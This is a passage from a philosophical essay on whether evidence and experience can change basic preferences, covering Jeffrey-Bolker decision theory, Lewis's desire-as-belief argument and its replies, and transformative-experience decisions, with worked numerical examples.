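The defense depends on there being worlds. In the table, "the friend recovers" behaves like a world only because the agent cares about nothing else. Suppose the agent also cares whether the friend is left with a lasting weakness, which reduces the value of recovery to 0.75. Half of the people who recover from strain 2 have this weakness, and nobody who recovers from strain 1 does. Before the agent knows the strain, "the friend recovers" has a desirability of about 0.96, without subtracting anything. When the agent learns that it is strain 2, this falls to 0.875, because recovery is now more likely to involve lasting weakness.

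One could treat "recovers fully" and "recovers with a weakness" as the outcomes instead, but the same thing can happen again. Broome illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on the chance of getting cramp, and how bad a swim with cramp is depends on the chance of drowning. In practice people stop refining the outcomes at some point, but they still leave out something that could matter.

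Bolker's axioms require the set of propositions to be *atomless*, which means that every proposition in it, except the contradiction, has a more specific one beneath it. The set therefore contains no complete worlds, and the desirability of every proposition depends partly on the agent's beliefs. Broome considers this a strong objection to separating outcomes from uncertain prospects, but not a conclusive one, because complete worlds remain plausible candidates for outcomes. Bolker uses atomlessness to prove his theorem, and an assumption made for mathematical convenience can't settle whether reality has a most detailed description.

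Even if we don't appeal to worlds, learning E does not change the desirability of a proposition that already includes E, as long as we don't reset the zero. For example, "Strain 2, and the friend receives A" is worth 0.2 both before and after the agent learns of strain 2. Learning something else might change that number, but it would not change the desirability of propositions that already included what was learned. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, similarly models preference changes that come from new beliefs by assuming that conditional preferences stay the same.

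So the agent's old attitudes, together with E, determine all its new ones. Desirabilities can shift constantly under Jeffrey's rule, but evidence cannot create a new taste. If the agent used to prefer B to A on the assumption of strain 2, and came to prefer A on learning only that the friend had strain 2, the rule could not explain the change. Something other than conditionalization would have affected what the agent wanted.

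Bradley's earlier paper *Conditional desirability* describes a conditional desirability as part of the agent's *present* attitudes, the part that comes from considering the possibility that the condition is true. So it is also not a forecast of how the agent will feel. An agent might predict that hearing of strain 2 would upset it so much that it stopped caring about anything, but that prediction gives it no reason now to be indifferent between A and B for a friend with strain 2.

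### Are any preferences immune to information?

Bradley doubts that any preference is immune to information, which fits well with a theory that has no fixed outcomes. He argues that Binmore's Aesop principle is false of most preferences. Beliefs about the weather, for example, should affect what people want to wear. Restricting the principle to what Binmore calls intrinsic preferences makes it nearly empty, because those preferences satisfy it by definition. Bradley adds that maximizing expected utility doesn't require anyone to have intrinsic preferences. An agent's preferences between acts must fit the values it gives their consequences, but those values can be conditional and open to revision.

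Someone who believes in basic preferences can reply that justification must end somewhere, and that some tastes, like the one for the smell of old books, have no further justification. These are good replies if Bradley means that everything a person prefers rests on some further preference and belief. But his examples may show only that people would have different preferences if they learned different things. On that reading there is little left to disagree about, because a preference can be basic, in the sense of resting on no other preference, and still disappear when the person learns bad news.

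The argument about chains is also weaker against Bolker than it may seem. His propositions can be divided without end, but they need not form an endless chain of reasons. The averaging formula requires the value of a swim to be consistent with the values of a swim with cramp and a swim without it, and it doesn't matter which the agent works out first. A finite mind could begin with an opinion about swimming and add detail only when needed. But it could not hold a separate opinion about every proposition in an atomless set, so Bolker's theory is an idealization too.

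### Demski's case against utility functions over worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2020) uses Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, each world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a rational agent has a utility function over these worlds, and a computer could calculate that function to any accuracy.

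Demski first objects that such a function has to start from the wrong things. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must include a way to find beauty in an arrangement of quarks. But in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the agent can value whatever it can think about, so the agent in the medical example can want its friend to recover without any view about particles.

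The second objection is that some utility functions can't be computed. Suppose you gain 10 units of utility if you ever press a certain button and lose 10 if you never do. No program can calculate this utility for every possible history, because if you never press the button, the program keeps checking later days and never reaches an answer.

Demski replies that an agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it can update each day. For example, it might start with a credence of 1/2 that it never will, 1/4 that it will on day 1, 1/8 that it will on day 2, and so on. If it hasn't pressed the button after one day, its credence that it ever will falls to 1/3, and after two days to 1/5. The expected utility of its situation falls from 0 to about −3.3 and then to −6. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so it should do that. (Demski admits that if waiting brought some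 benefit, an agent of the kind he favors might put off pressing it forever while still believing that it would eventually stop.)

In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that the first problem is real but doubts that Jeffrey and Bolker solve it. She says a solution would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how the agent updates their desirabilities from observations. She also thinks an agent can keep a utility function by defining it over people and other large-scale things, and treating physics as finer detail about how those things behave. Demski answers that people switch between quite different ways of describing what they value, and may never finish reconciling them.

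Kosoy's reply about computability is harder to answer. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. A computer can simulate this process but can't calculate the probability that the button ever gets pressed. So an agent that values events instead of worlds may still be unable to calculate what it needs. Kosoy also questions whether anyone needs to allow for utility functions like this one, which may leave an agent with no best policy.

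Another reader objected that utility functions apply to an agent's *model* of the world, which can be as simple as the decision requires. Demski replied that such a model is never complete, because the agent can always add another fact to it. This is the more persuasive part of his case, because it shows that an agent can have consistent values without evaluating a complete world. A theorist who believes in complete worlds can still describe the agent's values in terms of them.

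### Exchanging probability for desirability

In Savage's theory, an agent's preferences determine its probabilities exactly. In Jeffrey's they usually don't. Bolker proved that if one pair of probability and desirability functions fits an agent's preferences, other pairs fit them equally well. With certainties at 0, and apart from the choice of unit, the other pairs have the form

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X)),  V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X))

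where c is any number that keeps 1 + cV(X) above zero for every X. If c is positive, good news becomes more probable and less desirable, while bad news becomes less probable and more undesirable. The product of probability and desirability stays the same.

Before anyone identifies the strain, the agent in the table has a credence of 0.56 in recovery, and assigns a desirability of 0.44 to recovery and −0.56 to non-recovery. Setting c to 1 gives a second description, in which the agent is more hopeful but would take bad news harder. Its credence in recovery is about 0.81, and the desirabilities are about 0.31 for recovery and −1.27 for non-recovery. The two descriptions give the same ranking of all propositions, both before and after the agent conditionalizes on new evidence. If the agent learns that it has strain 2, its credence in recovery falls from 0.56 to 0.5 on the first description and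 from 0.81 to 0.77 on the second.

Savage avoids this result by using preferences between gambles that may be impossible. As Broome explains, Savage's agent might have to imagine that tomorrow's weather depended on the toss of a coin. Jeffrey thought a great advantage of his theory was that agents can keep their actual beliefs about what causes what, but this leaves their probabilities less exact. The probabilities become exact if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because c then has to be 0. A theorist can also determine them by asking the agent directly which of two propositions it thinks more likely.

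If credences are real states of mind, the agent may still have one credence in recovery and not the other, but the theorem shows that we may be unable to tell which from its preferences between propositions. This makes it harder to say how much two agents differ in their beliefs and how much in their values. The difficulty arises even without the more radical possibility that an agent responds to evidence by changing its utilities instead of its credences.

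### The belief pill again

The constant shifting of desirabilities gives the agent no reason to take the belief pill. The agent still compares its options using its present attitudes, so it prefers treatment A to the pill, as it did under the standard view.

On the scale where certainties are worth 0, the pill would reduce the desirability of recovery to 0, just as a real recovery would once the agent heard about it. The number falls because the agent has become certain, and it would fall in the same way if the friend died, so the fall doesn't show that the pill satisfies the desire. The pill can't raise an overall score on this scale either, because the agent's total situation is worth 0 both before and after. If we don't reset the zero, the score of the total situation would rise to 1 after the pill, but an agent that pursued that number would be making the mistake of JGWeissman's first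 program.

Jeffrey's theory allows an agent to value its own beliefs. "I stop worrying" is a proposition too, and if it is desirable enough, the agent will want the pill for the same reasons as an agent with belief-based utility.

Being given the pill can also be good news even if the pill itself does no good. Suppose the friend has already had treatment A, and a nurse who knows the results secretly gives the pill to the relatives of half the patients who are recovering and a tenth of those who aren't. If the agent finds out that it was given the pill before the pill takes effect, its credence in recovery should rise from 0.62 to 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.038), or about 0.89. Broome argues that Jeffrey's theory is a sound way to value such news, even if causal decision theorists are right that it is a poor guide to choice when an act is only a sign of something good. If the agent instead took a pill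 from the cupboard without knowing the results, doing so would normally give it no evidence about its friend, and the desirability would stay at 0.62.

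## The view that desires are beliefs about what is good

Under Jeffrey's rule, evidence can change how welcome a proposition is, but the agent's earlier attitudes always determine the change. This agrees with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who claimed that reason alone can never produce a desire. Hume thought reasoning could show people that they had chosen a poor means to a goal, but not that the goal itself was mistaken. He held that even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on the finger would not be contrary to reason.

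Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, connect this to Hume's general doubt that separate things are ever necessarily connected. If beliefs and desires are separate states, a perfectly rational person could believe that something is good without wanting it at all. In *Humean Nature*, Sinhababu defends a strict modern version of Hume's view, in which reasoning never changes what people want for its own sake.

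On the opposing view, wanting something is believing that it is good or that there is a reason to bring it about. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) trace the broader idea that desires are positive evaluations back at least to Aristotle. If basic preferences are beliefs about the good, then evidence about the good can change them, just as a rash can change the agent's credence about its friend's strain.

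David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988) describes a case that seems to favor Hume's opponents. A philosophy department has to choose between Neiss, who is your old friend and a pleasant colleague, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You don't want to vote for Meane, but you do because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis, who sides with Hume, replies that some desires are warm and others are cold. You have a warm desire to work with Neiss, which you feel as enthusiasm, and a cold desire to hire the best candidate, which outweighs it.

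Hume's opponents can accept that a cold desire moved you and add that this desire is the same thing as your belief about what would be good. Lewis thought he could use decision theory to refute one precise version of that claim.

### Lewis's argument

Suppose the agent in the medical example is wondering whether the doctors will tell its friend how serious the illness is. The agent knows that the news would make the friend sadder and that the friend could do nothing useful with it. It is unsure only whether honesty is worth the added sadness. Let T be "the doctors tell the friend" and G be "it would be good if the doctors told the friend".

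The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that a rational agent's desire for something always equals its credence that the thing would be good. Lewis simplifies by treating goodness as all or nothing and measuring desirability from 0 to 1. The thesis then gives

V(T) = P(G)

This has to hold whatever the agent learns. If it learns T, its credence in G becomes P(G | T), so its new desire for T must equal P(G | T).

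Lewis's other premise, *Invariance*, is that learning T doesn't change the desirability of T. The friend's hearing the truth is no better or worse for having actually happened. Put together, the two premises imply

P(G | T) = P(G)

so T and G must be independent. They could easily be independent to begin with. Suppose the agent has these credences:

| | Telling would be good | Telling would not be good |
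|---|---|---|
| The doctors tell the friend | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The doctors say nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 |

P(G) is 0.6, and P(G | T) is 0.3 / 0.5, which is also 0.6.

Now a chaplain whose judgment the agent trusts completely remarks, "Either they've told your friend, or it would be good if they did." The agent learns "T or G", which rules out the bottom right cell. The other three cells rise to 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, so P(G) rises to 0.75. But the remark ruled out nothing in the top row, so P(G | T) is still 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. T and G are no longer independent. If the agent now hears that the doctors have told its friend, its credence that this was good will fall from 0.75 to 0.6, because T alone makes the chaplain's remark true. By the desire-as-belief thesis, its desire for T must fall too, which Invariance forbids.

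The same thing happens whenever T and G are independent and the agent is unsure of both. So an agent that satisfies both premises can't conditionalize on every proposition it might learn. Lewis concluded that we must reject the desire-as-belief thesis.

Hájek and Pettit point out that weakening the thesis to an approximate match, or to proportionality, does not help, because the gap can be large. If T and G start out independent with a credence of 0.1 each, learning "T or G" raises P(G) to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53, but leaves P(G | T) at 0.1.

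This is Lewis's simpler proof, from 1996. The original proof used uncertain evidence, which shifts credences without making anything certain. Under such a shift the credence in G changes along a straight line, while the desirability of T changes as a ratio of two such lines, so the two come apart. The philosopher Graham Oddie thought that if the 1988 result was sound, it came about as close as any argument could to refuting the idea that there are facts about value. (Oddie also argued that it wasn't sound.)

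### What the replies give up

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set out three claims that can't all be true:

- The desire for something always equals the credence that it would be good.
- Learning that something is true never changes the desire for it.
- Whether something is true and whether it would be good are sometimes correlated, either before or after the agent learns something.

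A follower of Hume drops the desire-as-belief thesis. Its defenders have to revise it or drop one of the other two claims.

#### Making the credence conditional

The philosopher Huw Price proposed in 1989 that the desire for T should equal P(G | T), the credence that telling would be good given that it happens. In the example, this is 0.6 at the start and remains 0.6 after the chaplain's remark and after news that the doctors have told the friend. Invariance holds automatically, and T and G no longer have to be independent.

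Lewis did not claim that this was inconsistent. According to *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017), Lewis argued that Price's equation amounts to V(T) = P(something objectively good happens | T), with the same objective good for everyone. All rational agents would then share one fixed desire for that good, and their beliefs would only guide how they pursue it. Lewis had wanted to refute the idea that beliefs can play the role of desires even if rational people have different ultimate aims, so he called Price's view "not the right form of anti-Humeanism".

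Campbell thinks the original thesis survives in a similar way. He argues that anyone who accepts it must treat the credence that T would be good as the credence that a good state of affairs obtains given T, which is already conditional on T. Learning can then never make P(G) differ from P(G | T). Agents may also have different standards for a good state of affairs, so they need not share a single aim.

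However, no fixed proposition seems able to play this role. Lewis argued in the 1970s that no proposition's credence can match a given conditional credence through every change of belief. The chaplain's remark shows the problem, since it raises the credence in G without changing credences conditional on T. Campbell replies that Lewis's earlier results are controversial and would in any case be a different argument against the thesis. But a defender who relies on this reply still has to explain what "it would be good" expresses, if not an ordinary proposition.

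#### Letting "good" shift

Hájek and Pettit suggest that the word "good" works a little like "here", so the proposition it expresses depends on the agent's state of mind. Lewis's proof assumes that this proposition, G, stays the same when the agent's credences change. If G can change too, desire and belief can still match.

In the example, the chaplain's remark would have to change what counts as good. For "telling would be good" to keep a credence of 0.6 and stay independent of T, the new proposition must cover all the remaining cases in which telling happens and was good by the old standard, but only three fifths of those in which the doctors say nothing. Its credence is then 0.375 + 0.225 = 0.6, and its credence given T is also 0.6.

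Lewis expected this reply and called it "too easy", because for nearly any desire we can find *some* proposition with a credence of the right size, and there is no reason to think that this proposition is about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that some familiar theories of ethics supply a reason. On the kind of subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, "telling would be good" means "I approve of telling", so what the sentence says naturally depends on the speaker. These theories face an old problem about disagreement, since if you call something good and I deny it, we may both be reporting our own attitudes correctly. Hájek and Pettit think we can still argue usefully if we assume that our minds are alike, because a difference in attitude then suggests that one of us has made a mistake.

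The reply is more convincing for the word "right". Many consequentialists think the right act is the one the agent can expect to do the most good, and what it can expect depends on its credences. But this version doesn't help much with basic preferences, because the good the agent tries to promote stays fixed. Under subjectivism, an agent that discovers that telling is "good" has only discovered that it approves of telling, which is hardly evidence that could correct its approval.

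#### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List keep both of Lewis's premises but restrict what they apply to. They treat each possible world as a pair made up of all the ordinary facts and all the truths about what is good. The probability of a world is the probability of its factual part times the probability of its evaluative part. Learning that the doctors told the friend then changes no credence about value, and learning that honesty is worth the sadness changes no credence about the doctors. The desire-as-belief thesis and Invariance both hold for any purely factual proposition, as long as the claim that it would be good is purely evaluative.

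This construction excludes the chaplain's remark as something the agent could learn, because the remark mixes the two kinds of claim. If facts and values are independent, the agent also can't learn anything about the good from the fact that the chaplain *said* something, or from the experience of having once been lied to, because these are ordinary facts. Yet people who think evidence can change basic desires usually have this kind of evidence in mind.

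Bradley and List accept that facts and values can be correlated, and they think Invariance is no longer plausible when they are. If the doctors are wise, for example, their telling the friend is evidence that telling was good, so the agent should want it more after learning that it happened.

#### Rejecting Invariance

Lewis defended Invariance by considering cases so specific that they settle everything relevant, including what is good. In one such case, pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer horribly forever. Lewis said he had to value this case highly, because if it were actual, the suffering would be good. His actual opinion of pain made him think the case extremely improbable, but did not affect its value. If the value of each such case is fixed, learning that a proposition T is true can't change the value of T.

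Bradley and Stefánsson reply in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that this requires propositions that describe their own goodness, which a defender of the desire-as-belief thesis need not accept. They also argue that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's usual scale, on which anything certain has a desirability of 0.

Their second point holds only on that scale. Schwarz shows that Invariance follows from Jeffrey's formula if the zero stays where it was. Stefánsson had noted earlier, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, that Jeffrey himself made the assumption.

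Rejecting Invariance in this way also has an odd consequence for the thesis. If everything certain is equally desirable, then an agent that learns its friend has died must be as confident that the death was good as it would have been that a recovery was good, had it learned of a recovery instead. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this by letting the content of "good to such a degree" shift as the agent learns, much as Hájek and Pettit do. They add that the ranking of worlds by goodness can stay the same throughout, so the shift doesn't show that evidence has changed the agent's basic values.

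They don't defend Lewis's all-or-nothing version of the thesis, because they have a counterexample to it. Two of your friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. You are almost certain, say with a credence of 0.9, that it would be good to save Ann. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be about 1.8, which is impossible. With six friends in the water, your credence that it would be good to save any particular one could be no higher than one in six. The example doesn't rely on Invariance, and it shows that a credible version of the thesis has to allow degrees of goodness, so that being confident that something is good is distinct from believing that it is very good.

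### Gregory's version

Lewis argued against a rule about how strongly a rational agent desires things, while the philosopher Alex Gregory defends a claim about what desires are. In a summary of his 2021 book, Gregory (2022) proposes that to desire something is to believe that you have a normative reason to bring it about, meaning a consideration that counts in favor of doing so. He appeals to reasons instead of goodness partly to allow for characters like Satan, who may see reasons to do what he knows is bad.

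One of Gregory's main arguments combines two claims that philosophers often treat as rivals. Followers of Hume think only desires motivate people. Many others think beliefs about what one has reason to do can motivate. If such beliefs are desires, both claims are true. His other argument is that wanting a milkshake seems to make it rational to get one, and so does believing that you have a reason to get one. This would be unsurprising if the desire and the belief were the same state.

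On this view, desires can be correct or incorrect. In *Desire as Belief*, Gregory says that someone who would sacrifice the world to spare a finger is foolish because the preference misrepresents what the two are worth. Allan Hazlett's *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, which Gregory (2026) has since reviewed, also defends the idea that desires can be accurate or inaccurate.

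Many of the obvious objections involve people whose desires and beliefs seem to conflict. Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, discusses Sally, who knows she has excellent reasons to stop smoking but carries on. He thinks she does want to stop, and would say so if asked, but can't motivate herself. Desires can motivate people but don't always do so, he argues, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always. An addict who sees little reason to take heroin may have a weak desire that produces too much motivation, or a compulsion that isn't a desire at all. Hunger is partly a feeling in the stomach, which isn't a belief, and partly a desire to eat, which someone on a religious fast may lack.

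Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they make the view hard to test. If a person acts against their beliefs about reasons, Gregory can always say that the motivation didn't match the desire or that the state responsible wasn't a desire. The economists who explained every change of taste by a hidden commodity could defend their view in a similar way.

Gregory also sets Lewis's argument aside. His account avoids the problem of Ann and Bob because he takes the strength of a desire to depend on how weighty the person believes the reason to be, not on how confident they are that there is one. But Lewis had a similar argument, also based on Invariance, against theories with many levels of goodness. If Gregory wanted a precise rule connecting desires with credences, he would need to choose among the replies above.

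### Do desires respond to evidence as beliefs do?

Gregory's best evidence is that people reason about what to want. Someone offered a spare plane ticket to China will think about the sights, the food and the weather before deciding whether they want it. Testimony can also change a desire. Gregory once saw a thrilling trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* and a dull one for *The King's Speech*. He wanted to see only the second film, because friends and reviewers had told him that it was excellent and that the first was terrible.

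Gregory uses the films to argue against a rival theory, on which desiring something is like perceiving it as good. Appearances usually survive contrary evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. The trailers likewise still made the films look good, but Gregory's desires changed with his beliefs.

In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) defends the rival theory and thinks Gregory exaggerates how far desires respond to evidence. If you want a coffee but then remember that it would be your third before noon and would make you feel sick, the desire may disappear. McCormack explains this by saying that how good something appears depends on how you represent it, and you now represent the coffee as something that will make you ill. On this view, evidence can change a desire indirectly, by changing what you have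 in mind, but the desire survives if the evidence doesn't affect the feelings that pick out value.

The review of Gregory's *Desire as Belief* in *Mind* offers a counterexample. Someone who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie. They know it would taste awful and are certain they have no reason to drink it, but they still feel drawn to it. Gregory could say they also believe they *do* have a reason to drink it, but then their beliefs would contradict each other unusually blatantly. He could say the attraction isn't really a desire, but it is more than thirst, because the person is attracted by how delicious the paint looks. The reviewer thinks it is most natural to call it a desire that conflicts with the person's beliefs.

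The paint example is a good counterexample to the claim that every desire is a belief about reasons, but it leaves open whether some desires are. The evidence for Gregory's view has a similar limit, because the films, the plane ticket and the coffee all involve derived preferences. Hume could accept the film example, since Gregory presumably wanted to enjoy an evening at the cinema and his friends told him which film would provide that.

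According to the reviewer, Gregory argues against the view that reasoning can change only derived desires. Many desires, such as the desire for health, are not clearly basic or clearly derived, and reasoning can make them one or the other. Gregory thinks that if reasoning can do this, we should accept that it can change desires of every kind. This is a fair point against a sharp division between the two kinds of desire. But Hume's claim is about giving up something you definitely want for its own sake because of evidence that it isn't worth wanting, which is different from settling whether you want health for its own sake.

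### A fixed wish for the good

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offers a formula that both sides can accept. A rational person desires something to the degree that they expect good from it:

V(T) = Σ_i i × P(the world is good to degree i | T)

Suppose the agent thinks that if honesty matters in its friend's case, an outcome in which the friend is sad but knows the truth is good to degree 8. If honesty doesn't matter there, the same outcome is good only to degree 3. An outcome in which the friend is content and ignorant is good to degree 5 either way. With a credence of 0.6 that honesty matters, whether or not the doctors tell the friend, telling has a desirability of

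0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6

so the agent wants the doctors to tell its friend. Then a philosopher's argument lowers that credence to 0.3. The desirability of telling falls to 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5, and the agent now wants them to say nothing. Its expectations about how the friend would feel haven't changed at all.

Lewis's proof doesn't apply to this formula, which follows from Jeffrey's as long as worlds differ in how good they are. Like Price's proposal, the formula uses credences conditional on T, so the chaplain's remark wouldn't change the desirability of telling.

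Whether the philosopher's argument changed the agent's utility function depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include how good they are, the function is fixed, since an outcome that is good to degree 8 always has utility 8. The agent has learned only how good certain facts are. If outcomes include only ordinary facts, such as whether the friend is sad and whether they know the truth, the agent's ranking of them has reversed. Followers of Hume and their opponents can agree on all of this. Broome thinks they disagree about whether people's desires are what make a world good, as Hume's followers believe.

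The formula doesn't refute all of Hume's claim. The argument can move the agent only if the agent already cares about what is good and treats such arguments as evidence about it. Many people who want a friend to recover seem to want it for the friend's sake rather than because they care about what is good. They would still want it if a philosopher persuaded them that the recovery would be bad on balance.

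## The view that experience and new concepts can change basic preferences

Gregory and Broome describe people who come to want something because they have learned something in its favor. But people's desires also change when nothing they have learned gives them a reason for the change. Suppose a woman has always loved parties. She learns from a letter that someone close to her has died, and afterwards she no longer wants company.

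The information in the letter changed what the woman wants. Learning the winning lottery number gives someone a reason to prefer one ticket, because it shows which ticket will get them the money they already wanted. But the news of a death doesn't show that parties are a worse way of getting anything the woman already wanted. The letter caused her new preference without justifying it, as a blow to the head could have done.

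Jeffrey's rule suggests a way to check which of these has happened. Suppose that before the letter came, she thought about how she would value her evenings if this person had died. She gave an evening with friends a value of 6 and an evening alone a value of 3, perhaps because she expected to need her friends. If conditionalizing on the death is all that happens, those values should stay as they are, and she should still prefer company. If an evening with friends is now worth only 1 to her, something else has changed what she wants. But if she had given it a value of 1 on that assumption all along, the letter only activated a preference she already had. (Few people have such definite opinions about their own future grief, so the check is easier to describe than to carry out.)

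### Can the letter be explained by a fixed utility function?

A defender of fixed utility could say that the woman always wanted to enjoy herself, and that grief has made parties less enjoyable. Stigler and Becker explained addiction and fashion in much the same way. This implies that if she became convinced she would enjoy tonight's party as much as ever, she would want to go. If she still didn't want to, the defender would have to describe the outcome more specifically, for example as "enjoying myself without being disloyal to the dead". That description might fit some people, but the defender would also have to show that she cared about such loyalty before the letter arrived.

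We can test the explanation another way, because an agent with a fixed utility function that learns only by conditionalization will make the choices that its earlier self would have wanted it to make in that situation. Suppose the woman had once asked her friends to drag her out of the house if she ever became a recluse. It would then be harder to believe that she still wants the same things. But she might have made that request because she expected grief to distort her *beliefs*, for example by convincing her that her friends were tired of her.

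The same information can also change one person's preferences and not another's. Suppose two medical students prefer medicine to physics equally strongly, and both watch a patient die. They already knew that patients die and roughly how it would feel to see it happen. One switches to physics and the other does not. We could describe this by giving each preference a level of commitment and supposing an experience reverses the preference only if its intensity is greater than that level. An experience with an intensity of 7 would then reverse a preference with a commitment of 6 but not one with a commitment of 8.

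Commitment in this sense differs from strength. A fickle lover can want someone desperately and forget them within a week. Most people would do very little to have an extra $10 in the bank, but it might take a religious conversion to make them prefer having $10 less. But this model explains little unless someone can measure commitment and intensity without first seeing whether the preference changes.

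The letter is a good counterexample to the claim that information never changes a basic preference, but not to the more modest version of the standard view, on which facts never give an agent a *reason* to change one. A defender of that version can say that the letter, like a drug, causes a change without giving a reason for it. This is harder to say of experiences that seem to teach people something about what is worth wanting.

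### Transformative experiences

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) discusses one such experience, having a child. People often decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. Paul argues that deciding this way is not rational, whether the person becomes a parent or stays childless.

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what it is like, and they could not have learned this any other way. Her model is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all about the physics of color but has spent her life in a black and white room. Paul thinks no amount of reading would tell Mary what red looks like. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes someone's core preferences. Tasting a strange fruit is usually transformative only in the epistemic sense, but becoming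 a parent or, in another of Paul's examples, a vampire can be transformative in both senses.

Suppose a woman is comparing having a child with staying childless, and she cares most about how each life would feel. To calculate an expected utility, she needs a number for each possible outcome. Paul argues that she can't assign one to parenthood because she doesn't know what it would be like. Even if she could, the number would come from her present preferences, which having a child might replace. Paul suggests that she instead ask how much she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become.

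Many replies deny that parents-to-be are so ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about what being a parent is like. Paul answered that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. This answer protects Paul's argument but reduces the number of people it applies to.

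In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It would be reasonable to look. The example shows that people can assign a utility to an outcome without imagining it, though reports about parenthood are more mixed and it is less clear whose to rely on. Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know whether she will decline an epidural can't simply assume that she has a 50% chance of finding childbirth miraculous.

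Sometimes the woman can decide without the missing number. Suppose she gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.4, money 0.35 and the experience itself 0.25, and scores each option from 0 to 1 on each. Her partner wants a child, and money favors neither option. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, however bad the experience is. Staying childless scores at most 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.425. But this assumes that the experience can't count for more than a quarter of the total, and Paul thinks it might be so wonderful or terrible that it outweighs everything else.

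Paul also objects that someone who relies on other people's reports is not choosing authentically, because the choice isn't based on what the experience would be like for them. That may be a loss, but it concerns what kind of choice people want to make and doesn't show that the expected utility is undefined.

### Outcomes the agent can't yet imagine

Jennifer Carr's version of the problem, in *Epistemic Expansions* (2015), concerns credences instead of utilities. If a person can't think of some of an act's possible outcomes, they have no credence in those outcomes, so the act's expected utility is undefined. Carr notes that Paul may have had a different problem in mind. In Paul's version, the woman can think about the outcome "I have a child" but can't say how good it would be, whereas in Carr's version she can't distinguish the ways that having a child might feel, so the list of outcomes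 is incomplete.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept this account of the problem but think a rational choice is still possible. They add a *catch-all* to the list, which stands for whatever the agent has failed to think of. The agent can then ask how someone just like herself, but more aware, would value an outcome in the catch-all. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she would give parenthood in the catch-all case a value of 8, and a 0.3 chance that she would give it −4. She should now value it at

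0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−4) = 4.4

The formula applies if she expects nothing about herself to change except her awareness and the resulting values, expects her probability for the catch-all to stay the same, and doesn't mind which values she ends up with. She could base the predictions on similar past decisions. For example, she may have found that surprises after changing careers were sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad.

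Steele and Stefánsson also consider experiences that change a person's fundamental values. They say the agent should defer only to future selves that are more enlightened, not to one that is simply a different person. This is reasonable, but the present self has to decide which changes count as enlightenment. If the woman thinks new parents love their children only because hormones have clouded their judgment, she will ignore the future selves whose opinions might have changed her decision.

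The distinction between causes and reasons applies here too. Someone who tries a strange fruit and loves it may always have wanted delicious food and now knows where to find it. A parent who learns what it is like to love a child may also have always wanted that kind of love. But parents also come to care about the child, and many would give up their own happiness for the child's sake. An earlier wish to feel love doesn't justify that preference. The parent might say they have discovered how much the child matters, and someone who thinks desires are beliefs about the good would describe it the same way. A follower of Hume would say the experience caused them to care.

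### Choosing for changing selves

Suppose Rosa prefers a life of travel to having a child, but expects that she would be glad if she had one. Even if she knew exactly how her preferences would change, she would still have to decide whether to act on her current preferences or the ones she would have as a parent.

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks Rosa should maximize expected utility by her present preferences, as the agent in the medical example did when it refused the goal pill. This rule is simple, but it can set people against their future selves. A man who loves his work might expect to prefer fishing when he is old. If he dislikes the idea enough, he has a reason to save less, so that his older self can't afford to retire. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed that people in Rosa's position should ask which preferences they would prefer to have. But having a child might change Rosa's answer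 to that too.

*The value of risk in transformative experience* explains that Pettigrew answers the two halves of Paul's problem separately. When people don't know how much they will value an experience, he thinks they should average over the possibilities, using evidence from people like them. When their preferences will change, he thinks they should take a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose Rosa wanted a child when she was younger, and the scores are as follows.

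| | Weight | Have a child | Keep traveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past self | 0.1 | 7 | 5 |
| Present self | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Future self that the choice would produce | 0.3 | 9 | 5 |

The 9 is itself an average, because Rosa thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she would value having the child at 10 and a 0.2 chance that she would value it at 5. The totals are

Have a child: 0.1 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.8

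Keep traveling: 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.6

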